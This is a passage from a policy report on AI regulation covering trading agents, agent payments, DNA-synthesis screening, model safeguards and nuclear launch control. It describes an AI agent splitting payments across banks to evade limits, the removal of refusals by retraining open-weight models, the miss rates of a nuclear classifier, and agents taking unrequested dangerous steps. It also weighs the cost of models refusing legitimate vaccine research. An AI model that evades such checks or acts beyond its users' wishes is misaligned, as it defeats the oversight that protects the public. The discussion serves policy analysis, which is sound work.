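The register never opened, so its withdrawal is little evidence of whether registration works. It suggests, though, that proposals for AI registers should keep the list of names separate from any demand for trade secrets, since a firm can hardly claim that its name and address are intellectual property. Tarbert's point about the list of controls probably applies even more strongly to AI, where a list from 2015 would be useless by now. But leaving the details to the exchange works because an exchange loses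 business when its systems fail, whereas a website may lose nothing when an AI agent uses it to defraud somebody else.

### Trading agents built on language models

In a 2026 briefing, which does not bind firms or national authorities, ESMA explains how it expects existing rules to apply to AI. MiFID II and the detailed rules for firms don't mention AI specifically, but they cover any program that automatically sets a feature of an order. Suppose an analyst at Brackwater asks a language model for ideas and then fills in an order herself. In ESMA's view, this is not algorithmic trading, provided that a program doesn't carry out the order either. If the model sets the price and she only clicks "approve", this counts as algorithmic trading. ESMA's reading is sensible because firms could otherwise escape the rules by adding a human click.

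The firm also remains fully responsible for any algorithm it buys. If Brackwater built its agent on a model from a US developer, it could not blame the developer for failing to test it. Brackwater is better placed to meet its duties than the hotel owner whose agent ranks job applicants, because a licensed investment firm must already employ people who understand its trading software. ESMA notes that AI used for algorithmic trading does not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act. A trading agent would therefore not have to appear in the EU database.

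Numbering such an agent would be difficult. Hesse's decision path works for a program whose steps are fixed, but a language-model agent may consult different sources in a different sequence each time. If every new path needed its own number, almost every order would have a different one, and the numbers would no longer help to find patterns. A single number for the whole agent would hide large differences in behaviour. A reasonable compromise would be one number for each combination of model version, instructions and tools, with a stored log of the steps behind each order.

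Brackwater would also have to know when the model changed. ESMA recommends that firms consider new tests after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A firm that rents a model over the internet may not know when the developer has adjusted it, so the firm would need a contract that locks the version or requires notice of changes.

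Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable. This standard is hard for a large language model to meet. Source code, which the CFTC wanted, would not help much, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training. An investigator would learn more from the instructions the agent received, the data it read and the orders it sent.

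### Payments and crypto

An agent that sends money faces fewer checks than one that sends orders to an exchange. A bank can refuse a payment, but an ordinary transfer has no equivalent of fields 4 and 5 to show whether the customer or a program decided on it. Under know-your-customer rules, which Arbel and colleagues compare to thin identity, banks identify the account's owner but not the agent using it.

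Demand for such agents is considerable. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category. The researchers mainly fear that criminals' agents, or agents that nobody controls, will accumulate large sums faster than regulators can react. New payment protocols for agents make transactions easier to trace but do not limit how much an agent can acquire. The measures they discuss include compliance checks before an agent may pay for anything, limits on the kinds of transactions it can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

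The hard blocks used in trading suggest how a spending limit could work. A bank might let Jonas's agent spend up to 500 euros a day, a limit only Jonas could raise. ESMA insists that traders not get around a block by splitting a large order into small ones. The bank would similarly have to count the day's total, since an agent could split 5,000 euros into ten payments of 500. But an exchange sees every order it receives for a security, while a bank sees only its own accounts, so an agent with accounts at ten banks could still spend 500 euros from each.

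A kill function would help less with payments than with trading. An order may wait on an exchange until somebody fills it, but an instant transfer is complete within seconds, which leaves nothing to cancel. The bank would have to withdraw the agent's permission to pay and then try to recover the money.

Hadfield and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that strict limits could drive agents to cryptocurrencies. Anyone can open a crypto wallet without showing identification, and a completed transfer generally can't be reversed. The network accepts a transfer signed with the right private key, whether a person or an AI agent holds the key. An agent shut out of the banks might earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden wallets, which would make the agent harder for officials to find than if it had a bank account.

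The objection is serious for an agent that nobody controls, but less so for ordinary users. Jonas will not convert his savings into crypto just because his agent needs his approval to spend more than 500 euros, but he might if the bank banned agents altogether. Limits that apply only to large or unusual payments would push fewer people away from banks than a general ban, and they would still slow down an agent trying to build a fortune through the banks.

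Extending identity checks to the whole economy would close more of the gaps, but Hadfield and colleagues consider this onerous and hard to apply evenly. They suggest starting with the models. Developers could train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse crypto transactions unless a person explicitly approves them. This would cost little and would stop a well-behaved agent from switching to crypto simply because a bank had turned it down. A criminal could still give the approval, or download an open-weight model and train the refusal away. Only the businesses that exchange crypto for ordinary money and the sellers of whatever the agent tries to buy would then be in a position to stop such an agent. It may never need a bank if sellers of computing power accept crypto from buyers they haven't identified.

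## Biology: limits on models and checks on DNA orders

Like a stock exchange, a company that makes DNA to order receives every order through its own computers and can refuse any of them. Lawmakers who fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon can therefore require DNA suppliers to check orders, as well as limit what models do. As of late 2026, developers have set most of the limits on models themselves, while checks on DNA orders are becoming compulsory for part of the US market.

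### The senators' framework of 2024

In April 2024, US senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group, proposing federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The proposal never became law.

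The text, which AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces, would have covered a model that met two conditions. Its training had to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also had to be either a general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The duties would then have followed the model from the chips to its release:

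1. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
2. The developer would notify an oversight body before training began, build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the model from theft.
3. Before release, the developer would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a licence.

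The licence would have tiers. A developer might be allowed to publish a low-risk model for anyone to download, but could offer a riskier one only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The senators left open whether a new agency, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a committee of several agencies would decide.

This is full licensing, but narrower than the kind Guha and colleagues criticise. The evaluators would have considered only whether the safeguards against four named threats were sufficient, which is easier to test than whether a general-purpose model is safe. The framework does not define "sufficient", so the evaluators would still have needed to define it.

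In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised the proposal but objected that it dealt only with misuse. MIRI worries mainly about AI systems that people cannot control, and it argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The objection matters more now that agents work alone for days, because a safeguard that recognises malicious requests does not stop an agent from taking a dangerous step nobody requested.

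### Limits that developers set themselves

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Biomedical research and cybersecurity organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The arrangement closely resembles the senators' middle tier, except that Anthropic decides who qualifies and could change the rules at any time.

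Developers build such safeguards in roughly two layers. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks the dangerous parts. Anthropic began using classifiers to block help with biological and similar weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. A classifier suits a split release because the company can loosen it for one customer without retraining the model.

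Suppose Ines runs a vaccine laboratory at a university. She wants to know which changes in a virus would let it escape the antibodies her vaccine produces, since a good vaccine should still work after those changes. Someone trying to make the virus more dangerous could ask the same question. A model given only the text of the question can't reliably distinguish them, and Ines saying that she works on vaccines doesn't prove that she does. If her university successfully applies for Mythos, Anthropic can look at the institution, its research and its safety procedures instead.

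Approving a university does not determine what each of its members may do. If forty people and several agents share its access, Anthropic may be unable to tell which of them asked a worrying question. The university would need a separate credential for each user and agent, and someone to read the alerts.

*Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommended that developers take the more drastic step of keeping hazardous information out of the training data. Users cannot easily get a model to reveal something it never learned. But Ines could not get that knowledge from it either, whatever approval she had, and a capable model might work out some of what the developer left out. A split release keeps the knowledge in the model and controls who can use it, so it depends on the developer keeping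 the model on its own servers. Chaudhry and Klein call the release of a model's parameters "an irreversible act".

### Specialised biological design models

Ines may also use biological design models, which work with DNA or proteins instead of conversation. These models learn patterns from large collections of biological sequences and can propose new ones, such as one for a protein that binds to a particular part of a virus. They may be unable to explain how to obtain materials or run a laboratory, but they can do design work that a chatbot does badly.

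The senators' framework would have missed most of these models. It would have covered a bioengineering model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners published in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24, roughly a fiftieth of that. McKernon and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^23 for models in hazardous fields, which would have included Evo 2.

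Under proposals for managed access, developers would keep the riskiest design models on their own servers and open them to researchers who apply. A developer could let anybody use the model for ordinary enzymes, but ask for proof of identity and affiliation before it works on dangerous viruses, and keep a log of those requests. Chaudhry and Klein wanted significant restrictions on the use and parameters of any specialised system shown to be dangerous. If Ines's agent used the design model, the developer would have to check that the agent was working for her and that she was entitled to the result.

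Academic groups build many of these tools, and managed access would be harder for them than for Anthropic. A group of six people has nobody to vet applicants from abroad. Other scientists check and improve open models, often by retraining them on their own data, which is difficult when they can only send requests to somebody else's server. It makes sense to reserve managed access for the few models that tests show to be dangerous, and for governments to pay for the vetting.

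Another option is to control the data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the governance of biological data separately from that of general-purpose models and biological tools. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data for safety reasons. This protects even an openly published model to some extent, until someone retrains it on the missing data.

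### How much do models help?

The case for all these limits depends on whether models make a weapon easier to build. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

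The models made no significant difference. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

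This trial is better evidence than a written test, because a model can score well on biology questions without helping anyone do lab work. But hardly anyone in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a useful amount of help. It also tested novices rather than trained biologists, who might need only the model's advice. Most importantly, it tested models from mid-2025, and those available in December 2026 are far more capable. The result is a reason to doubt alarming claims made about models in 2025, but it is weak evidence about Mythos.

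The newer assessments come mainly from developers. Anthropic uses two risk thresholds, a lower one for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for new types. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

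These assessments justify keeping safeguards on the general release, although, unlike the trial, they don't measure what a person could achieve in a laboratory. A company also has a commercial interest in the result. Governments could usefully fund a trial like Hong and colleagues' every year, using current models and including some participants with laboratory training. The need for practical skill may also protect people less in future. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that automated laboratories and AI agents compound the risk from better models. They still consider DNA synthesis the key place to intercept misuse, because that is where a digital design becomes physical material.

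### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy synthetic DNA by sending a sequence of letters to a supplier, which builds the molecule. Screening adds two checks before the order ships. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.

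If Ines orders part of a dangerous virus for her vaccine, the software flags the order for review by an employee of the supplier. The employee confirms that Ines works at the university and that her laboratory has permission for such work, then ships the order. If a buyer with no laboratory ordered the same thing, the supplier should refuse the order and report it.

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could synthesise poliovirus. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government published its first guidance in 2010. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, large suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones were inconsistent. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis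 screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it.

AI design tools can weaken the sequence check, because a list of known dangers may not include a new design. Updating the screening software helps to some extent. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated programs on sequences that AI had redesigned and found that two detected them robustly, while upgrades improved the other two. Design tools could also help suppliers by watermarking their output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. A supplier that found the watermark would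 know that the design came from a participating tool, but could infer very little from its absence.

### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening, which replaced a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The government will phase in the requirement by October 2027.

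To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with a program verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will test both the screening programs and the suppliers with mock dangerous orders, whereas earlier rules relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

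The policy thus contains a register and a counterparty check, but it reverses the roles in Hadfield's proposal. Sellers are on the register, and buyers have to consult it. This register is far easier to run than a register of agents because there are only hundreds of DNA suppliers, they have names and premises, and most want to be listed because universities buy so much from them.

Buyers can be penalized too. If Ines bought from a supplier not on the list, she could lose her grant at once and be barred from federal funding for up to five years. The violation could also count against her whole university, so the university has a strong reason to block such purchases in its ordering software.

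The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines will have to run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. The government encourages, but does not require, trade-ins and buy-backs of machines already in laboratories, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

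The largest gap in the screening rules is that they don't cover customers without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. A supplier with both federally funded and other customers may find it simpler to screen them all, but one that sells only to private firms has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, told reporters that he hopes suppliers will apply the checks to every customer anyway.

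NIST may also struggle, because it has less than a year to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, and the policy makes this work "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether the money will arrive.

### Bills in Congress, and the rules elsewhere

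The Senate's main bill would cover the private market too. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in January as S. 3741. It would give the Department of Commerce a year to write rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to people in the United States. Inspectors would audit suppliers and place test orders at random intervals, and could revoke the approval of those that failed. Courts could fine a company up to $750,000 for a violation, and an individual up to $500,000.

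A House bill with a similar purpose, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). The House has passed only H.R. 3029, on 21 July (BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025)). That bill supports voluntary standards and would not require anyone to screen orders (House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*). All three bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

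Support for a mandatory rule is unusually broad. The heads of the major AI companies signed an open letter in its favour in June 2026, along with AI sceptics and life scientists, according to HEAL Security, which republished the letter. DNA companies such as Twist and Ginkgo have also endorsed legislation. They already pay for screening and lose business to competitors that don't. AI companies benefit too, since a check at the DNA supplier costs them nothing and reduces the pressure to limit their models, though their self-interest doesn't make the check a bad idea.

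California acted alone when its governor signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026)). The bill's May version barred suppliers and equipment makers from selling in the state unless they followed the federal framework as revised in September 2024, and it excluded any later revision (California State Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026)). Five weeks after the governor signed, the White House replaced that framework. This is a good argument for letting an agency update the technical details, as S. 3741 would require at least every two years. The May version also capped the penalty at $1,000, a negligible amount for a large supplier (California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026)).

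Screening of DNA orders is voluntary in Britain. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country, but it carries no penalties. In August 2026, ministers were considering legislation, and one option was to amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate (The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026)). The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of an EU Biotech Act, which Mehta and Hopkins expect to be adopted in 2027.

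| Rule | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding and five years' exclusion | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers to people in the US | $750,000 for a company | In the Senate |
| UK guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | In use, and ministers are considering a law |
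| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Proposed |

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares the same three models: voluntary guidance, a condition on public funding, and a rule for the whole market. Only the third covers a private buyer who chooses a supplier because it does not screen. A rule in one large market would also have some effect abroad. US buyers account for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a US mandate could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the US.

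### Orders placed by an AI agent

S. 3741 does not mention AI agents, and NTI's and CITI Program's accounts of the US national policy describe no separate procedure for them. The sequence check does not need one because, under either the bill or the policy, the software would flag a dangerous sequence whether Ines typed it in or her agent sent it overnight.

The customer check works less well when an agent places the order. It confirms that the university has an account and a legitimate use for such material, but not that anyone there wanted this particular sequence. The supplier could usually assume that someone did when only people placed orders, but an agent may have misread its instructions or be following somebody else's. If the supplier's employee writes to ask what the order is for, the agent may answer that too.

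Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter ID checks for agents that synthesise biological material, but these would be excessive for most orders, since the great majority of synthetic DNA is harmless. A rule for flagged orders would be enough. The supplier could require a named person at the customer's laboratory to confirm the order in a way the agent cannot, such as by a telephone call to a number the university has registered. Orders could also carry a field that shows whether a person or a program chose the sequence, like the fields that identify trading algorithms, so that an investigator would know whether to question Ines or examine her agent's logs. Suppliers that want a place on the US list will have to keep records for eight years anyway, so one more field would add little work.

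### The cost to legitimate research

The same knowledge serves vaccine work and weapons work, so both kinds of restriction will sometimes block legitimate researchers. A DNA supplier has the customer's name and address and a few days before delivery to ask questions, whereas a model has to respond within seconds, often to an unidentified user. The model will therefore have to refuse more legitimate requests to match the supplier's level of safety, or else it will let more dangerous ones through.

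The harm from refusals is also hard to see. If a supplier delays Ines's order, she can complain, and the supplier has a record of the delay. If Fable declines to discuss her virus, she may drop the idea, and nobody counts the vaccines that arrive later as a result. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat, and overly broad safeguards would weaken defence as well as attack.

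The option to apply for a less restricted model helps established institutions most. A famous university will probably get approval for Mythos quickly, but a start-up with four employees or a laboratory in a poor country may not, even if its work is just as valuable. The Senate bill would similarly favor established institutions by letting suppliers review orders faster for institutional customers with a record of legitimacy, such as accredited universities. It would also allow exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products, which would benefit everybody.

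Screening is cheap by comparison. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites an analysis for the UK which estimated that each pound spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits, and adds that free software has lowered the cost for small suppliers. The benefit figure depends on guesses about how often a rare catastrophe would happen. The costs are more certain, but suppliers do not bear all of them. Esvelt expects the US policy to give biosafety officers at research institutions much extra work. The 2030 goals in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) include screening by more than 80% of suppliers, as well as low cost and little friction for legitimate customers.

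Suppliers can tell Ines from an impostor more reliably than a chatbot can, so it makes sense to screen all DNA orders strictly and limit what widely available models refuse. These models could explain to anyone how vaccines and viruses work, and withhold only the detailed help that would matter most to a weapon-maker. But DNA screening is not enough on its own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can obtain dangerous pathogens without buying synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

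## Nuclear weapons and nuclear knowledge

The phrase "nuclear technology" covers both the use of AI in launch decisions and the risk that AI models will teach users how to build a bomb. Governments can screen DNA orders because the buyer needs a supplier, but a president who orders a nuclear launch needs nothing from an outside company, so only the government itself can keep AI out of that decision. Keeping bomb-building knowledge from users is a separate problem that mostly concerns AI companies. The senators' 2024 framework dealt only with dangerous models and would not have affected launch decisions.

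### Who may decide to launch

In April 2023 two Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have banned spending federal money on using an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill defined this as human control over the targets and the time, location and manner of use.

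The American Institute of Physics' tracking pages for the House and Senate versions of the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act list no action on either bill after its introduction. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first joint statement on the subject, but it defined no terms and set up no checks.

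A month later, the US defence act for 2025 made a similar principle part of American law. Under the provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This means a launch order should take effect only if people act, for example by turning a key. AI should also not compromise the procedure for confirming that an order is genuine. The section is a statement of policy and contains no penalty.

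Congress considered stronger rules in 2026. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a March bill that would prohibit the military from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the defence act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier.

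On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. The June ban will bind the Pentagon only if Congress includes it in the final act. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) warned in July that the final provisions on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both chambers' drafts.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A year later, the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

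The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the states that voted against it. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, no nuclear-armed state voted for it, so China, India and Pakistan did not support it either. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

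### A filter on the warning screen

Suppose an early-warning network detects forty objects that could be missiles. An AI system classifies thirty-seven as satellites, debris or sensor faults. It shows the duty officers only the other three, labelled "attack, 94% likely". The president joins the call six minutes before the missiles would land and orders a counterstrike, which officers launch.

A human made the decision and humans carried it out, but the president knew only what the filter had left on the screen. Perhaps all forty signals came from one faulty satellite, and an officer who had seen them together would have noticed the common source.

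| Text | What people must control | Legal force | Does it reach the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision | Political pledge | Probably |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | Targets, and the time, location and manner of use | None, since it lapsed | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge | No |
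| Section 1638, 2024 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy in US law | Hardly |
| Senate draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | None unless enacted | Not through the ban itself |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | Not binding | Yes |

The 2023 bill does not cover the filter because it uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which must be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a filter does neither. Section 1638 even includes a statement by Congress that AI could strengthen early-warning networks.

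The 2022 pledge has a wider reach because it covers "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated that it would keep a human "in the loop" for both, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But the Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" concerns a person who selects and authorises targets, so it is unclear what the phrase requires of a warning system. A government could argue that it is enough for an officer to click "confirm" on each alert. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, does not accept that a trader's click turns an automated order into a human one, but nobody has made a comparable ruling for nuclear warning.

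Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, calls a legal requirement for human oversight "essential but insufficient", partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Time pressure makes this worse. A president with an hour to decide could ask for the signals the machine discarded, but six minutes would probably be too short for that.

Banning AI from early warning would be a mistake, though, because AI might prevent some false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect failing sensors. This could help because technical failures have caused several nuclear false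 alarms.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because an attack with only five missiles made little sense to him. A better filter might have recognised the sunlight, but Agahi doubts that AI systems understand enough of the political and military context to judge, as Petrov did, what the United States would plausibly do. Agahi also cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against acting on inadequately verified intelligence.

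To cover the filter, a rule would have to regulate the warning system itself. It could require that the screen show which signals the software discarded and why, and that at least one source of warning bypass that software. The Senate draft has some useful provisions of this type. It would require systems to give their operators adequate monitoring data, and would require the Pentagon to test the systems under realistic conditions and record near misses. These provisions would help only if they cover warning filters. The Pentagon has also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

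None of this would give the president more time. Governments can do that only by adopting plans that do not require them to launch before incoming missiles land.

### Secrecy and export law

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 already restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The government holds that this applies even to a private person who works out a design without seeing a secret document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing restricted data is a crime if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so.

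Suppose Petra, an engineering student in Prague, asks an American chatbot about the inside of a nuclear bomb, and the model combines published papers into a workable design. The Act was written for people and a model cannot be imprisoned, so prosecutors would have to pursue the company and show it had reason to believe the model's answers would help a foreign nation. That would be easier to show if the company had found such answers in its tests and released the model anyway than if it had never tested for them, which gives companies a reason not to test.

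The closest precedent is a case from 1979. The government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule can override freedom of speech. It remains uncertain how the rule would apply to a model that pieces together information in the same way.

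Export law covers less sensitive knowledge, such as how to build a reactor or enrich uranium. Under a regulation called Part 810, the US Department of Energy must authorise transfers of such technology abroad, and it reviews transfers of enrichment technology case by case, whatever the country. Publicly available information is exempt, so the chatbot may explain to Petra how a centrifuge works. But if a reactor company's AI agent emailed confidential drawings to a supplier in another country, that would be an export, just as if an engineer had sent them.

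The difficult case in between is a model that generates an improvement to a centrifuge that nobody has published. That answer is not public, even if all of the model's training data was. Export law is written for exporters who know what they are sending and to whom. A chatbot company sends millions of answers a day and usually doesn't know what they contain or who receives them, unless software checks the conversations.

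### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic cannot easily write that software alone because the full list of what to look for is secret. The Department of Energy knows the list, and its experience with such secrets is one reason the senators' framework, as AGORA reproduces it, named the department as a possible licensing body.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported on 21 August 2025 that the company had built a classifier with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear arsenal. Anthropic describes the work roughly as follows:

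1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that separate weapons questions from questions about energy, medicine or policy, at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the list.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations.
4. Anthropic wrote artificial test prompts based on NNSA examples and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

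The artificial prompts let Anthropic keep its users' conversations private and the NNSA keep its secrets. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that there were more than 300.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its errors were therefore all missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

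Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the eighty. Nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. In a million of them, such a classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000, which would make a few dozen real attempts at misuse hard to find.

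The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations, flagging people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is a fair test of whether it works outside the laboratory, though the testers used deliberately suspicious prompts, which a careful spy would avoid.

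Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but no law requires them to adopt it.

### Why missed questions matter less here

A biology classifier that missed one harmful question in twenty would be more worrying than a nuclear classifier that did, because anyone with a good answer about a virus might order the DNA and use an ordinary laboratory, while someone with a perfect bomb design still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. Making either material takes large, expensive plants, which governments license, and governments also control exports of the plants' parts. In most countries that have the material, IAEA inspectors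 measure it and put cameras and seals on it.

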